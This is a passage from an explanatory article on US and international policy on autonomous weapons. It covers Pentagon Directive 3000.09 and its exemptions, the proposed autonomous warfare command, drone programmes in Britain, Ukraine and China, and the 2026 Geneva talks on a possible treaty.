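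The memo also sets out the command's mission, which is to build affordable uncrewed forces quickly, adapt them, and keep "winning the cost exchange", meaning to make an enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. That is a sensible aim after a war that used up so many expensive interceptors, but it is unrelated to how fast a person can approve a shot. Hegseth similarly said in his speech that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

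The command may not get all the powers Hegseth wants. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create a command under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that giving it its own budget and buying powers may require new legislation. Vincent, however, writes that the command itself must be authorised by statute. A Senate bill would create a similar command with weaker buying powers. Support in Congress looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has.

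On 1 October, the US Army's acting secretary ordered a separate command for autonomous systems and told officials to prioritize fielding several types by fiscal year 2028, including artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

Hegseth has also tried to speed up the approval of defences against drones. Under a memo he signed on 28 September, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons. The combat record supports the view that delay is a problem, since a crew can't use a radar or gun that is still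 awaiting approval. But a rushed review could miss a fault like the one that made Patriot's software mistake a Tornado for a missile.

### Where the Pentagon does argue that people are too slow

The argument about human reaction time appears in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to the new text, the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg saw a copy, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

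The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, where a person starts each action. It foresees systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it, which would put the person on the loop. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

This is a forecast, like the US commission's warning about drone swarms in 2021. The passages Bloomberg quotes give no figures for how long people take or how much time they would have. They also cover targeting in general, including planned attacks such as the first day's strikes on Iran. Evidence about gun crews can't justify removing people from that kind of planning.

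### Britain, Ukraine and China

Britain has tested small groups of drones and has larger plans. In a 2021 trial at RAF Spadeadam in northern England, three operators managed 20 fixed-wing drones of several types. That is about seven drones per operator, within the range of five to ten that one person can probably supervise individually. Other trials used eight drones.

The UK government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. In the government's example, a sensor on a ship or in space finds a threat, and then a fighter, a drone or a cyberattack disables it. Information would pass between services faster, as it did in the US Army's experiments with satellite images, and a person could still approve the attack. The 2026 Defence Investment Plan also sets out a vision of lethal drone swarms.

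Ukraine has gone further with automatic aiming, because it needs cheap ways to stop Russian drones every night. In 2025, the state fundraising platform UNITED24 presented Sky Sentinel, a turret whose software aims a heavy machine gun at drones. UNITED24 put the price at about $150,000 and said a prototype had shot down four Shaheds. Reports said the turret finds, tracks and shoots at targets with almost no human involvement.

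A turret like this saves time mainly by aiming well. Suppose its gun can hit drones up to 1.5 km away. A drone flying straight at it at 51 m/s is in range for 29 seconds, so five seconds of human approval would leave 24 seconds for shooting. A jet-powered drone at an assumed 150 m/s is in range for only ten seconds, so the same approval would take half the available time. Faster drones therefore strengthen the case for letting the turret fire by itself, unless the crew can approve the target before it comes within range.

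China's public record on swarms consists mostly of demonstrations. In 2017 CETC, a state-owned electronics company, flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. In 2020 one of its institutes released a video of a truck with 48 launch tubes firing small attack drones. These demonstrations show that China can launch many drones quickly and fly them in formation, but not whether the drones would divide up targets while being jammed. There is no public record of China using a swarm in combat. But the demonstrations, along with Kania's finding that some Chinese officers expected machines to outpace people, are enough to make American planners worry about falling behind.

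### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive's central rule is that designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

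The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, though press reports often say it does. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch. If that level of judgement is appropriate to the situation, the weapon may then select and attack targets without further human approval.

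The directive lets commanders delegate an attack in advance but restricts what the weapon can do after launch. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match what the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Developers also have to test weapons against an enemy that adapts, train the operators, and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off.

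Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Whether a weapon needs this approval depends on what it does and where.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that circles until an operator selects its target | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Drone that looks for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous weapon, because a type of tank is not a "specific target group" | Yes |
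| Automatic gun that protects a staffed base from drones, with an operator who can stop it | Exempt if it defends against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | No |
| The same gun, with no way for an operator to stop it | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Software that breaks into computer networks | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that only recommends targets to people | Outside the directive, because it is not a weapon | No |

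The third row matters most for the argument about speed. American policy already accepts that people may be too slow to approve each shot in a sudden or very large attack, and an exemption makes automatic defences easier to adopt in that case. These defences must still meet the rules on human judgement, testing and legal review. The exemption covers the defence of bases and crewed vehicles, and a separate one covers uncrewed vehicles on operations.

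Both exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This limit protects people less than it seems to, because the Pentagon has long counted aircraft as materiel, even those with a crew on board. A gun could therefore qualify for an exemption and still kill a pilot by mistake, as the Patriot missile system did in 2003.

The last row leaves out much of what went wrong at Minab. The directive would not have required a senior review of Maven, because Maven only recommended targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole process, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Software like Maven would then come under review, but the category would be very broad, since most modern attacks depend on software at some stage.

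### How firmly does the policy bind?

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The review may also have been rare in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In January 2023 an official declined to say whether any had done so since. The prospect of a review may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or developers may have designed them to fit the exemptions, but the public record doesn't show which.

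The Pentagon's broader guidelines on AI are weaker still. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, asked officials from ten AI projects about them. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after its release, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, drawn from more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, so the other projects probably don't get much closer attention.

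In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Just Security argued that the update should tighten the definitions and leave the rest largely unchanged, because officials and commentators routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

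Some members of Congress want to put parts of the policy into law so that a new defence secretary could not rewrite them alone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the annual defence bill that would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill doesn't define that judgement, so the hardest question would remain unresolved, as it is under the directive. The reporting rule might do more. If it had covered Maven, Congress would have had a right to some of the facts about Minab that the Pentagon still has not released.

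When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may well be current practice with AI, but the directive does not guarantee it. Whether the first claim is true also depends on which decisions count as critical, since nobody approves each shot from a Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

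### The talks in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. From 2023 their experts had the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

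One dispute was over how to describe the human role. By 2025 the working draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the central rule of the American directive mentions judgement but not control. The difference matters for a weapon that no one can contact after launch. An officer who launches one of Russia's V2U drones may have used judgement in choosing the place and time, but apparently can't call it off afterwards. A text that required only judgement could permit such a launch, but one that also required control might forbid it, depending on whether limits set beforehand count as control.

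The United States and Russia sought late changes to this passage before the experts finished in September 2026. The experts agreed on a text with no legal force. It set out elements of a possible instrument without determining the instrument's legal nature, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

That left the legal question to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed that the conference begin negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference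 settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

| Stage | What the experts were to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate from 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument | Left open |
| Proposal by seven countries, November 2026 | Negotiate an agreement | Binding |
| Decision of 21 November 2026 | Develop an instrument within two years | Left open, but the experts can recommend that it be binding |

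The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements, but it falls well short of what most governments wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Decisions still require consensus, so any government can block binding rules again in 2028.

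Supporters could avoid the veto by leaving the convention and writing a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China, whose autonomous weapons worry campaigners most, never joined either treaty.

### The case for each side

Governments that resist binding rules fear giving an advantage to a rival that ignores them. Requiring a human decision would slow the side that complied, and inspectors would struggle to verify that a rival was complying too. The United States has also argued for years that existing law covers these weapons and that automation can make attacks more accurate. The laws of war do apply, and they require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

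Jamming gives these governments a better argument than speed does. A rule that a person must approve each attack just before impact would make many drones useless once they lost their radio link, even if the operator had plenty of time. Operation Spiderweb's drones had backup software in case they lost the link. Such a rule would be a serious disadvantage for a country such as Ukraine, whose enemy jams heavily. Jamming is a weaker argument against having any binding rule, because a treaty could allow a weapon to finish an attack on an object that a person had already chosen.

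China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but its 2018 position paper described them as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn beyond what people expect. Almost no weapon that a military would want has all five characteristics, so a ban on this basis would not cover the drones in development today.

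Campaigners are concerned that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. That makes it hard to judge the danger to civilians beforehand and to hold anyone responsible afterwards. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition in calling for a protocol within a year. They argued that armies would otherwise come to depend on these weapons before any rules existed. The UN human rights office has added that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people.

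The combat record supports the worry about not knowing what a weapon will hit, as with the drone in Zaporizhzhia, if Ukrainian investigators are right. It gives less support to the idea that requiring a human decision would prevent the worst mistakes. People approved the strike on the school in Minab and fired at the Tornado, and a person probably fired at the F-15Es over Kuwait. A rule requiring a human decision would have to cover what that person knows and how long they have to check it. Otherwise, an army could comply by having someone approve attacks they have no way to check.

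### Would the rules cover automatic defence against drones?

Most proposals for an agreement on autonomous weapons would cover automatic defences but not ban them. A gun that selects and engages drones by itself is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But the Geneva talks are about *lethal* autonomous weapons, and NetNewsLedger notes that not every automated defence counts as one. A government could argue that a gun that shoots only at drones falls outside this category because drones have no crew. The current mandate leaves the experts to work out which weapons an agreement would prohibit and which it would only regulate.

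Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. The Red Cross wants to prohibit those that target people or are unpredictable. Both would restrict the rest. A crew that switches on a gun for six hours, limits it to small, low-flying drones and can turn it off would probably comply with either proposal. Neither would require a person to approve each shot, so governments that oppose a treaty because they need fast defences against mass attacks are objecting to a requirement its main supporters have not proposed.

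In its 2021 position, the Red Cross suggested limiting autonomous weapons to places where no civilians are present. Applied strictly, that would allow an automatic gun on a warship but forbid one on a rooftop in Kyiv, where it would protect civilians, though its falling bullets could also hit them. A workable rule would probably have to compare the harm from the gun with the harm from the drones it stops, and the result would differ between a power station on the edge of a city and a block of flats in the centre.

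The other difficulty is that a light aeroplane or helicopter can look much like a large drone on radar, so a gun set to fire at drones could fire on people it was not meant to target. If an agreement allows automatic fire at objects, its drafters will have to decide how reliably a system must rule out people on board before it fires.
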